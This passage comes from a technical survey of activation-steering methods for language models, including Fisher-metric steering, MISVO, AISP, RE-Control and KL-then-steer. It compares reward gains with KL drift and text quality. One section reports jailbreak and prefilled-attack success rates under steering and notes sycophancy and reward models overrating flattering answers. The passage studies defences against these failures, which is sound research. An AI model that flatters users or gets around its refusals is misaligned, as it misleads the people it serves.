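Wang and colleagues also tried using $H$ at the middle layer without carrying it back through $J$. On GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, this gave higher off-target KL at every layer, with median ratios from 1.35 to 3.56. The results on Llama-3-8B were inconclusive. On Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, the resulting direction was almost parallel to $q$ at the early and middle layers, so using $H$ without $J$ barely changed the direction there.

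### The deepest layers

FishBack's advantage largely disappears about three quarters of the way through the larger models. At layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, only 1 of 18 comparisons was statistically significant, compared with 15 of 17 at layer 8. On Qwen3-8B, the count fell from 15 of 18 at layer 6 to 2 of 18 at layer 27.

Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to a smaller condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $G$, because this ratio limits the possible saving. But on Llama-3-8B the condition number hardly changes between layer 16 (about 4,000) and layer 24 (3,900), while the number of significant comparisons falls from 10 to 1. By the formula above, a condition number of 3,900 would still allow a saving of nearly a thousandfold, so this limit can't explain the loss of a twofold advantage.

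The direction of $q$ better explains how much FishBack saved. At the deepest layers, FishBack saved more when $q$ pointed towards directions that strongly affect the output, with rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.62 on the two models. GPT-2 Small doesn't follow this pattern. At layer 11 of its 12 layers, all 18 comparisons were significant, but the correlation was negative, and the paper doesn't explain why.

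### What off-target KL misses

Off-target KL leaves out changes among the listed verbs, such as "runs" being replaced with "walks" when steering towards "-s" endings. Verb forms had at least 70% of the probability in every test text, so the measure covers at most 30% of the original distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the direction that is least disruptive overall is also least disruptive outside the concept. But off-target KL is a good approximation of disruption outside the concept only when the verb forms have little of the probability, and they chose texts where the verb forms have most of it.

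Every test is also limited to a single next-token distribution. The models didn't write responses, so none were scored. The results support the choice of direction for a narrow grammatical change, but they don't show whether FishBack prevents oversteering over hundreds of tokens or finds responses with higher rewards.

### Predicting the saving in advance

Picozzi tests the same idea with objectives that can cover several tokens, such as how much more probable a truthful continuation is than a false one under the model. This objective sums the log-probability differences over the whole continuation, which makes it closer to a reward than an objective based on a verb ending. Picozzi uses the damped natural gradient directly for each step, without FishBack's fixed cosine.

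The paper also gives a more general argument against Euclidean length. Doubling one number in a hidden state and halving the weights that multiply it would not change the model's behavior. It would change the Euclidean direction, but the undamped Fisher direction would still have the same effect. Comparisons across ten models fit this argument. Distances between next-token distributions ranked pairs of texts more consistently across models (an average rank correlation of 0.88) than distances between middle-layer hidden states did (0.62). Damping with the identity matrix, as in both papers' experiments, makes the direction depend partly on the arbitrary coordinates again.

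In the main steering test, Picozzi used $G$ to predict the ratio of the disturbance caused by the Euclidean step to that caused by the natural-gradient step, then measured the actual ratio. The test covered 11 models from six families, three objectives and three depths. Over 3,515 measurements, the actual ratio was typically 0.967 times the predicted one. The predictions were less accurate for stronger steering. Averaged over models, the actual ratio fell from 0.92 times the predicted one at the smallest of three strengths to 0.76 times at the largest. The natural-gradient step's advantage was greatest at early and middle layers, as in FishBack's tests on the larger models.

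When both methods recomputed their direction after every step, the Euclidean paths accumulated 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence. These savings are much larger than FishBack's, but the figures are hard to compare. Picozzi added up the divergences between successive steps and changed the objective by at most 0.4 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. FishBack pushed some concepts to 90%, where the quadratic approximation is less reliable.

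Another experiment is closer to the reference-prefix KL that MISVO approximates. Picozzi averaged $G$ over four reference prompts, found one steering vector from four other prompts, and added it unchanged to eight new ones. In all 24 combinations of model, objective and target, the average effect on the new prompts was in the intended direction. Token-level KL summed along fixed continuations of the reference prompts was about three to six times lower than with Euclidean steering. But $G$ was computed from those same reference prompts, so the reduction may not carry over to other text. No experiment used a reward model to score sampled responses.

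### States that no prompt can produce

Even a steering vector that disrupts the model very little puts it in a state that ordinary text doesn't produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the steered hidden state. A model accepts only a limited number of prompts, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered state almost never matches one of them exactly.

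The proofs cover random steering vectors and differences between averages, under assumptions about how the model's parameters were initialised. Someone could choose a vector that makes the steered state match another prompt's state at one position, but the states would almost surely differ at the next. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a safety failure under steering doesn't show that a user could cause the same failure by prompting.

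The result applies equally to a vector with no noticeable effect and to one that ruins the text, because only exact matches count, so it doesn't measure damage. A prompt could also lead the model to write the same text as steering does, but from a different hidden state. Given this result, a KL penalty can't keep steered states within the set that prompts produce, but it can keep their predictions close to the reference model's.

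### KL-then-steer: training the model to tolerate steering

An older method changes the model instead of choosing a gentler vector. In KL-then-steer, which Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, developed for Llama-2-7B-chat, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta,v} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

where $\pi_{\theta,v}$ is the model being trained, with steering vector $v$ added, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model without steering. Training adjusts LoRA parameters on 200,000 ordinary chat examples while the vectors vary at random. One batch in eight has no steering, which helps preserve normal performance. The run took about 12 hours on one GPU.

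Taken literally, this objective would remove every effect of steering, wanted or not. Stickland and colleagues found that vectors that make the model more cautious still worked on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They attribute this to training only on ordinary requests, which look very different from jailbreaks.

The experiments measured attacks that used jailbreak prompts and attacks that started the model's answer with the opening of a harmful response. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to judge the quality of answers to 80 ordinary multi-turn questions.

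| Model | Steering strength | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefilled attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At the highest steering strength, both models blocked the same share of attacks, but the trained one lost half a point less on MT-Bench. Its score still fell about 1.5 points compared with no steering. At a strength of 0.5, steering hardly reduced either quality or the success of prefilled attacks.

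According to the paper's abstract, the best method prevents 44% of jailbreaks, but this result depends on adding DPO fine-tuning. The figure doesn't exactly match the published tables. With KL-then-steer, DPO and light steering, the jailbreak success rate fell from 20.3% to 13.5% or 10.6%, depending on the size of the DPO adapter, a reduction of 33% or 48%. DPO and light steering without KL-then-steer lowered the rate further, to 13.4% and 7.7%, but with slightly lower MT-Bench scores, so KL-then-steer mainly helped preserve quality.

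The same trained model also performed better than the original when steered with a vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. On multiple-choice questions where the user suggested an answer at random, the original model chose the suggestion 71% of the time without steering. Steering lowered this to 41%, with 37% of answers correct. The trained model, also steered, chose the suggestion 35% of the time and got 41% of answers correct. One training run can therefore help with more than one kind of steering. But all these vectors were differences between averages, and vectors from a reward search may push the model in directions it hasn't been trained to handle.

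## Reward gained against distortion caused

MISVO and AISP usually find higher-scoring responses than Best-of-N with the same number of samples. To assess the distortion this causes, researchers have computed simple statistics of the finished text and measured how far steering moves the token probabilities. Some have also used a second judge to check whether the responses are really better.

### Diversity and coherence scores

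The papers on RE-Control, AISP and MISVO report the same two text scores. The diversity score measures repetition within a single response. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the score multiplies the shares of distinct n-grams for three lengths:

$$\text{diversity}(y) = \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{distinct } n\text{-grams in } y}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in } y}$$

A response that never repeats a pair of tokens scores 1. If each word is one token, "I am sure I am sure I am sure" has 3 distinct pairs out of 8, 3 distinct triples out of 7 and 3 distinct runs of four out of 6, so it scores about 0.08.

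The coherence score is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a network called SimCSE produces for the prompt and the response. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a response that goes off topic scores low.

The diversity and coherence scores miss many failures. If a search produced the same fluent answer 256 times, every copy would keep its high diversity score, because the score is calculated separately for each response. A false answer, or a flattering one that the reward model overrates, can be as varied and as close to the question as a true one. A response that repeats the prompt gets the highest possible coherence score.

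Incoherent text can still score high on diversity. In the experiments of Kanai and colleagues, ARGS on Gemma3-4B had the highest diversity (0.949) but also the lowest reward (−14.1) and a coherence of 0.195. Its text had little repetition but was mostly unrelated to the question.

### Where the text collapses

The next table gives diversity followed by coherence on HH-RLHF, where some of RE-Control's runs failed.

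| Model, guiding reward model | Best-of-N | AISP | RE-Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraRM | 0.74, 0.64 | 0.80, 0.62 | 0.78, 0.62 |
| Vicuna-7B, UltraRM | 0.86, 0.62 | 0.87, 0.62 | 0.80, 0.61 |
| Gemma3-4B, UltraRM | 0.72, 0.65 | 0.77, 0.63 | 0.35, 0.39 |
| Llama-3-8B, Eurus | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.76, 0.64 | 0.28, 0.08 |
| Vicuna-7B, Eurus | 0.87, 0.63 | 0.87, 0.62 | 0.07, 0.03 |
| Gemma3-4B, Eurus | 0.71, 0.66 | 0.80, 0.65 | 0.00003, 0.03 |

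A diversity of 0.00003 means the model repeated almost the same few tokens until the end of its output. RE-Control's text collapsed in all three Eurus runs and partly in one UltraRM run. On SHP, its diversity stayed between 0.79 and 0.86 and its coherence between 0.54 and 0.65.

The settings may have caused RE-Control's collapse. Kanai and colleagues tuned the learning rate of its value function and took the other settings from its published code. Eurus scores have a much larger scale than UltraRM scores, so the value function's gradient is larger too, and a step size that suits one reward model can be far too large for the other. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because the Eurus runs on SHP did not collapse. Kong and colleagues also saw no collapse in their own HH-RLHF experiments, where RE-Control raised Vicuna-7B's diversity from 0.816 to 0.824 and its coherence from 0.568 to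 0.579.

AISP's text shows no such failure. Its diversity was higher than Best-of-N's in eight of the twelve settings and lower in the other four, with differences of up to 0.09. Its coherence was slightly lower than Best-of-N's in all six HH-RLHF settings, by at most 0.016.

Entesari and colleagues report the same scores for MISVO. For AISP on MBPP+, the table uses the λ with the higher pass rate.

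| Task, model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, LFM2.5-1.2B | 0.688, 0.671 | 0.726, 0.663 | 0.719, 0.654 |
| SHP, Gemma3-4B | 0.721, 0.632 | 0.741, 0.631 | 0.728, 0.632 |
| SHP, Llama-3-8B | 0.700, 0.671 | 0.757, 0.665 | 0.716, 0.672 |
| SHP, Phi-4 | 0.718, 0.636 | 0.769, 0.634 | 0.735, 0.636 |
| MBPP+, LFM2.5-1.2B | 0.613, 0.605 | 0.603, 0.677 | 0.588, 0.680 |
| MBPP+, Gemma3-4B | 0.596, 0.594 | 0.610, 0.593 | 0.596, 0.586 |
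| MBPP+, Llama-3-8B | 0.584, 0.598 | 0.637, 0.598 | 0.568, 0.601 |

On SHP, MISVO's responses repeat themselves slightly less than Best-of-N's. On code, MISVO's diversity is lower on two models, by 0.025 and 0.016, and equal on the third. These differences are about as large as the variation between seeds, and repetition is a weak sign of damage in code because programs have to reuse variable names.

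The largest gap in coherence is also on code. With LFM2.5-1.2B, both steering methods scored about 0.68 and Best-of-N scored 0.605. AISP's programs matched the prompt more closely than Best-of-N's but passed fewer tests.

### How far the probabilities move

A steered model can diverge far from the reference model without repeating itself, so Entesari and colleagues also measured the reference-prefix KL. They generated responses with the reference model, computed the KL between the steered and reference next-token distributions after every prefix, and summed these values over each response. The next table shows results for LFM2.5-1.2B on 100 SHP prompts. Vector length is the combined Euclidean length of the steering vectors at all positions.

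| Method | Best reward | Vector length | Reference-prefix KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO (frozen Fisher penalty) | 9.60 | 339.9 | 47.5 |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 474.6 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,631.7 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | none | not measured |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459.3 | 120.1 |
| Euclidean penalty | 8.39 | 48.3 | 0.92 |

The differences in KL are much more certain than those in reward. Across prompts, the KL has a standard deviation of 12.9 for MISVO and 38.3 for unpenalised steering, so with 100 prompts the averages are uncertain by only about 1 and 4 nats. The average rewards are each uncertain by about 0.3. MISVO's Fisher penalty clearly reduced the KL by more than two thirds, but MISVO's 0.29 lead in reward over unpenalised steering could be due to chance. Unpenalised steering already beat Best-of-N by 0.42, so the penalty accounts for less than half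 of MISVO's lead over Best-of-N.

If every response had the full 512 tokens, MISVO's KL divergence of 47.5 nats would average about 0.09 nats per token, and AISP's 303.9 about 0.59. By Pinsker's inequality, MISVO would then shift at most about 22% of the next-token probability on average, and AISP at most about 55%.

Yet AISP's text was more diverse than MISVO's on this model and the other three, and its coherence differed from MISVO's by less than 0.01 on each. One could detect a collapse like RE-Control's from the diversity and coherence scores, but not the sixfold difference in KL. Entesari and colleagues measured KL only on LFM2.5-1.2B, so nobody knows how far AISP drifted on Llama-3-8B, where it achieved a higher reward than MISVO.

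MISVO's drift of 47.5 nats is larger than its objective seems to justify. At $\lambda = 1$, the objective subtracts one point of reward for each nat of divergence, so this drift is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by at least 47.5 points. Skywork's scores for responses to the same prompt differ by only several points, so the real increase must have been far smaller. Either the frozen quadratic is much lower than the KL divergence for these vectors, or noise in the reward gradient moved them further than the objective justifies. This matters more to someone who keeps generating text with the final vectors than to a user who only wants the best response from the search, for whom it hardly matters.

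### Was the Euclidean penalty simply too strict?

The Euclidean penalty gave the lowest reward in the table, but that may reflect its weight rather than an advantage of the Fisher penalty. Entesari and colleagues give $\lambda = 1$ as their setting and report no separate tuning for any of the penalties, and the same weight has a very different effect under each of these two.

The Euclidean penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|u\|^2$. At $\lambda = 1$, it subtracts more than 1,100 points of reward for vectors of length 48.3, although they produce a divergence of only 0.92 nats. That is over a thousand times what a KL penalty of the same weight would subtract. For the penalty to be about one point per nat, the Euclidean weight would have to be below 0.001.

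Setting either penalty's weight to zero gives unpenalised steering, so lowering the Euclidean weight would move the result from a reward of 8.39 at a KL of 0.92 nats towards 9.31 at 162.2 nats. MISVO's KL lies between these two, and its reward of 9.6 is higher than both rewards. Some intermediate Euclidean weight might also reach 9.6. Finding out which penalty gives more reward at the same KL would require running each with several different weights.

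Two results still suggest that the Fisher penalty would do better in such a test. The unpenalised vectors are 1.4 times as long as MISVO's, which would roughly double the KL divergence if it grew with squared length, but the divergence more than tripled. MISVO's vectors apparently point in less disruptive directions, though their shorter length also keeps them closer to the range where the quadratic approximation holds. Wang and colleagues found that, at GPT-2's hidden layers, the Fisher metric differs from the Euclidean one by over 97% in relative spectral norm, a measure of the largest discrepancy in any direction.

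The Euclidean run's model hardly differs from the reference model, so its 256 samples should do about as well as Best-of-256, but its reward is 0.50 lower. Best-of-N's top-p sampling could explain this gap. If so, MISVO started about half a point behind Best-of-N, and steering improves the reward by more than the difference between their scores.

### AISP's drift depends on its settings

Kanai and colleagues measured KL for several settings of AISP on 100 SHP prompts. The second row uses the settings from their main SHP experiment with Llama-3-8B and UltraRM.

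| Method | KL | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| AISP, λ = 0.1, α = 0.9999 | 140.9 | −2.15 |
| AISP, λ = 0.3, α = 0.9999 | 90.6 | −2.13 |
| AISP, λ = 1, α = 0.9999 | 19.3 | −2.12 |
| AISP, λ = 0.3, α = 0.99 | 18.9 | −2.75 |
| AISP, λ = 10, α = 0.99 | 2.98 | −3.37 |
| ARGS | 78.8 | −5.11 |
| RE-Control | 0.17 | −9.30 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 reduced the KL by 86% without lowering the reward, so most of the drift at the smaller value did not improve the reward. A larger $\lambda$ spreads the weight over more rollouts, which averages out more of the noise and keeps the vectors shorter. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for the number of steered tokens. Performance usually peaked with 20% to 80% of tokens steered, and steering more brought no further gain and sometimes made the responses worse.

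Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.99 reduced the KL just as much, but also reduced the reward by 0.62. The correction term from the AISP section probably explains the difference. At $\alpha = 0.99$, this term varies between rollouts about as much as the reward term does, so it partly determines which rollouts AISP follows.

RE-Control barely steered the model in this setting, with a KL of only 0.17 nats. Its low reward on SHP is close to what an ordinary single response would earn, and is weak evidence of what stronger value-function steering could achieve. Its diversity score of 0.84 is also roughly that of the unsteered model. Best-of-N scored only 0.69 in the same setting, even though it doesn't steer at all. The reward model may favour longer answers, which have more room for repetition. A fall in diversity can therefore come from selection or sampling settings as well as from steering.

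Given these results, Entesari and colleagues may have run AISP at a high-drift setting. They set $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.999$ but don't state the $\lambda$ they used on SHP. The vectors are about as long as AISP would produce if a single rollout had nearly all the weight in every step, which happens when $\lambda$ is too small for the scale of the reward.

The KL per token fits this explanation. Responses in the table above have at most 128 tokens, so the KL is at least 1.1 nats per token at $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.71 at $\lambda = 0.3$ and 0.15 at $\lambda = 1$. AISP's 0.59 in the comparison with MISVO is close to the figure for $\lambda = 0.3$. The models, rewards and prefixes differ, the last because Kanai and colleagues used text from the steered model. Still, a larger $\lambda$ would probably have greatly reduced AISP's KL, perhaps with no loss of reward. It is unclear how much of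 MISVO's advantage would remain, especially as MISVO's $\lambda$ was also a single untuned value.

### Why these figures don't compare with Best-of-N's

For N = 256, the KL of Best-of-N is at most 4.55 nats. MISVO's figure of 47.5 is about ten times as large, but it measures a different quantity, so the two can't be compared directly.

MISVO's figure uses prefixes from the reference model, while the bound for Best-of-N is a sequence-level KL, and the two kinds of KL can differ widely. Suppose the reference model starts its answer with "Sure" 99% of the time and "Sorry" 1% of the time, and steering makes it always start with "Sorry". This adds 4.6 nats to both KLs at the first token. Suppose the later steering vectors then cause 10 nats of divergence after "Sure" but only 1 nat after "Sorry". The reference-prefix KL is about 14.5 nats, because it is mostly measured on answers that the steered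 model no longer writes. The sequence-level KL is 5.6 nats. If the later vectors caused more divergence after "Sorry" than after "Sure", the sequence-level KL would be the larger one.

The figures also describe different responses. The bound for Best-of-N covers the response the user receives, while MISVO's figure covers only the final steering vectors. MISVO gives the user the best response from any step of the search, and choosing that response also changes the distribution. With the Euclidean penalty, for example, the model moved by only 0.92 nats, but the user still gets the best of 256 samples, which is close to ordinary Best-of-N.

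AISP's figures come closer to a sequence-level KL. For each prompt, Kanai and colleagues sampled one response from the steered model and added up its log-ratios. But they sampled from the token probabilities computed with the mean vectors added, while AISP decodes greedily under noise. They also left out Best-of-N because its next-token distribution is hard to define, but the sequence-level bound, which is 5.93 nats for N = 1,024, allows a comparison without it.

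If rewards are normally distributed, a sequence-level KL of 19.3 nats can raise the average reward by at most 6.2 standard deviations. Best-of-1,024 sampling raises it by about 3.2 with less than a third of the KL. Unless AISP's steered model gains close to 6.2 standard deviations, much of its drift doesn't increase the reward, even at the most favourable setting in the table.

The rewards in that table also can't be compared directly with the main results for Best-of-N, because AISP with the same settings scored −2.13 on these 100 prompts and −1.39 on the 1,000 prompts of the main experiment. A proper comparison would measure sequence-level KL and reward on the same prompts for every method. Best-of-Poisson, a variant of Best-of-N that Khalaf and colleagues introduced, could serve as the reference curve because it comes very close to the best possible reward at each KL.

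### Judges that did not guide the search

MISVO's SHP results were scored only by the Skywork model, which also guided the search. Skywork has only 0.6 billion parameters, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that smaller proxies gave worse gold scores. MBPP+ also used the same tests to pick the best program and to grade it. A program can pass these tests and fail others, so the pass rates of all the methods are probably somewhat too high.

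AISP has had more outside checks. Kanai and colleagues used UltraRM to score the responses found with Eurus. They also had GPT-4 compare 100 pairs of responses per setting in each of three trials. The table gives the percentages of AISP wins, draws, and Best-of-N wins.

| Model, guiding reward model | SHP | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraRM | 51.3, 6.7, 42.0 | 41.0, 18.0, 41.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Eurus | 47.0, 7.7, 45.3 | 46.3, 10.0, 43.7 |
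| Vicuna-7B, UltraRM | 35.3, 30.3, 34.3 | 25.0, 50.0, 25.0 |
| Vicuna-7B, Eurus | 36.0, 36.0, 28.0 | 32.3, 34.7, 33.0 |
| Gemma3-4B, UltraRM | 53.0, 5.7, 41.3 | 44.0, 19.3, 36.7 |
| Gemma3-4B, Eurus | 52.7, 8.3, 39.0 | 47.3, 11.0, 41.7 |

AISP won more comparisons than it lost in nine of the twelve settings, tied in two and lost narrowly in one. Its average lead was 7.6 points on SHP and 2.5 on HH-RLHF. With about 300 judgements per setting, each lead is uncertain by five or six points, so few of the individual results mean much. Together, they suggest a small real improvement. Even in the setting with the largest reward gain, AISP won only 56% of the comparisons that were not draws.

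GPT-4 always received AISP's answer first. Language models that judge pairs of answers often favour one position, and a slight preference for the first answer could produce an average lead of five points. The prompt told GPT-4 not to let the order affect its judgement, but swapping the answers in half the comparisons would have been a better safeguard.

With GPT-4 as the judge, AISP led by about 5 points whether UltraRM or Eurus guided the search. By UltraRM's scores, the gain was more than twice as large when UltraRM guided the search than when Eurus did. GPT-4's judgments didn't show this extra gain, as one would expect if part of it reflected quirks of UltraRM's scoring.

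AISP's advantage over Best-of-N was smaller on two other benchmarks than on the HumanEval programming problems. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, Kanai and colleagues compared each answer with lists of true and false answers. By one measure of word overlap, AISP's answers were closer to the true ones 42.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for Best-of-N. By another, the figures were 47.9% and 45.8%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges responses to varied instructions, AISP's win rate was 2.86% and Best-of-N's was 2.24%, with standard errors of more than half a point. After a correction for response length, the rates were 5.64% and 3.95%.

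A higher reward can also come with a lower win rate. When Kong and colleagues tested Falcon-7B, a version of controlled decoding that predicts the final reward from unfinished text achieved an average reward of 4.40, against 3.51 for RE-Control. But GPT-4 preferred the controlled decoding responses to the human-approved answers only 49.6% of the time, compared with 58.0% for RE-Control's. The controlled decoding responses also scored lower on diversity and coherence than the unmodified model's, so in this case those scores were some sign of the problem.

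Entesari and colleagues' independent run of AISP on SHP adds little evidence about quality, because Skywork was again used both to steer the responses and to score them. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) describes a better test, which steers an image generator with one of several models of human preference and scores the images with the others. Steering with HPSv2 produced images that scored higher on PickScore than the best of 1,000 ordinary samples, and steering with PickScore did the same on HPSv2. MISVO's winning responses could be checked this way without a new search, by scoring them with a second reward model.
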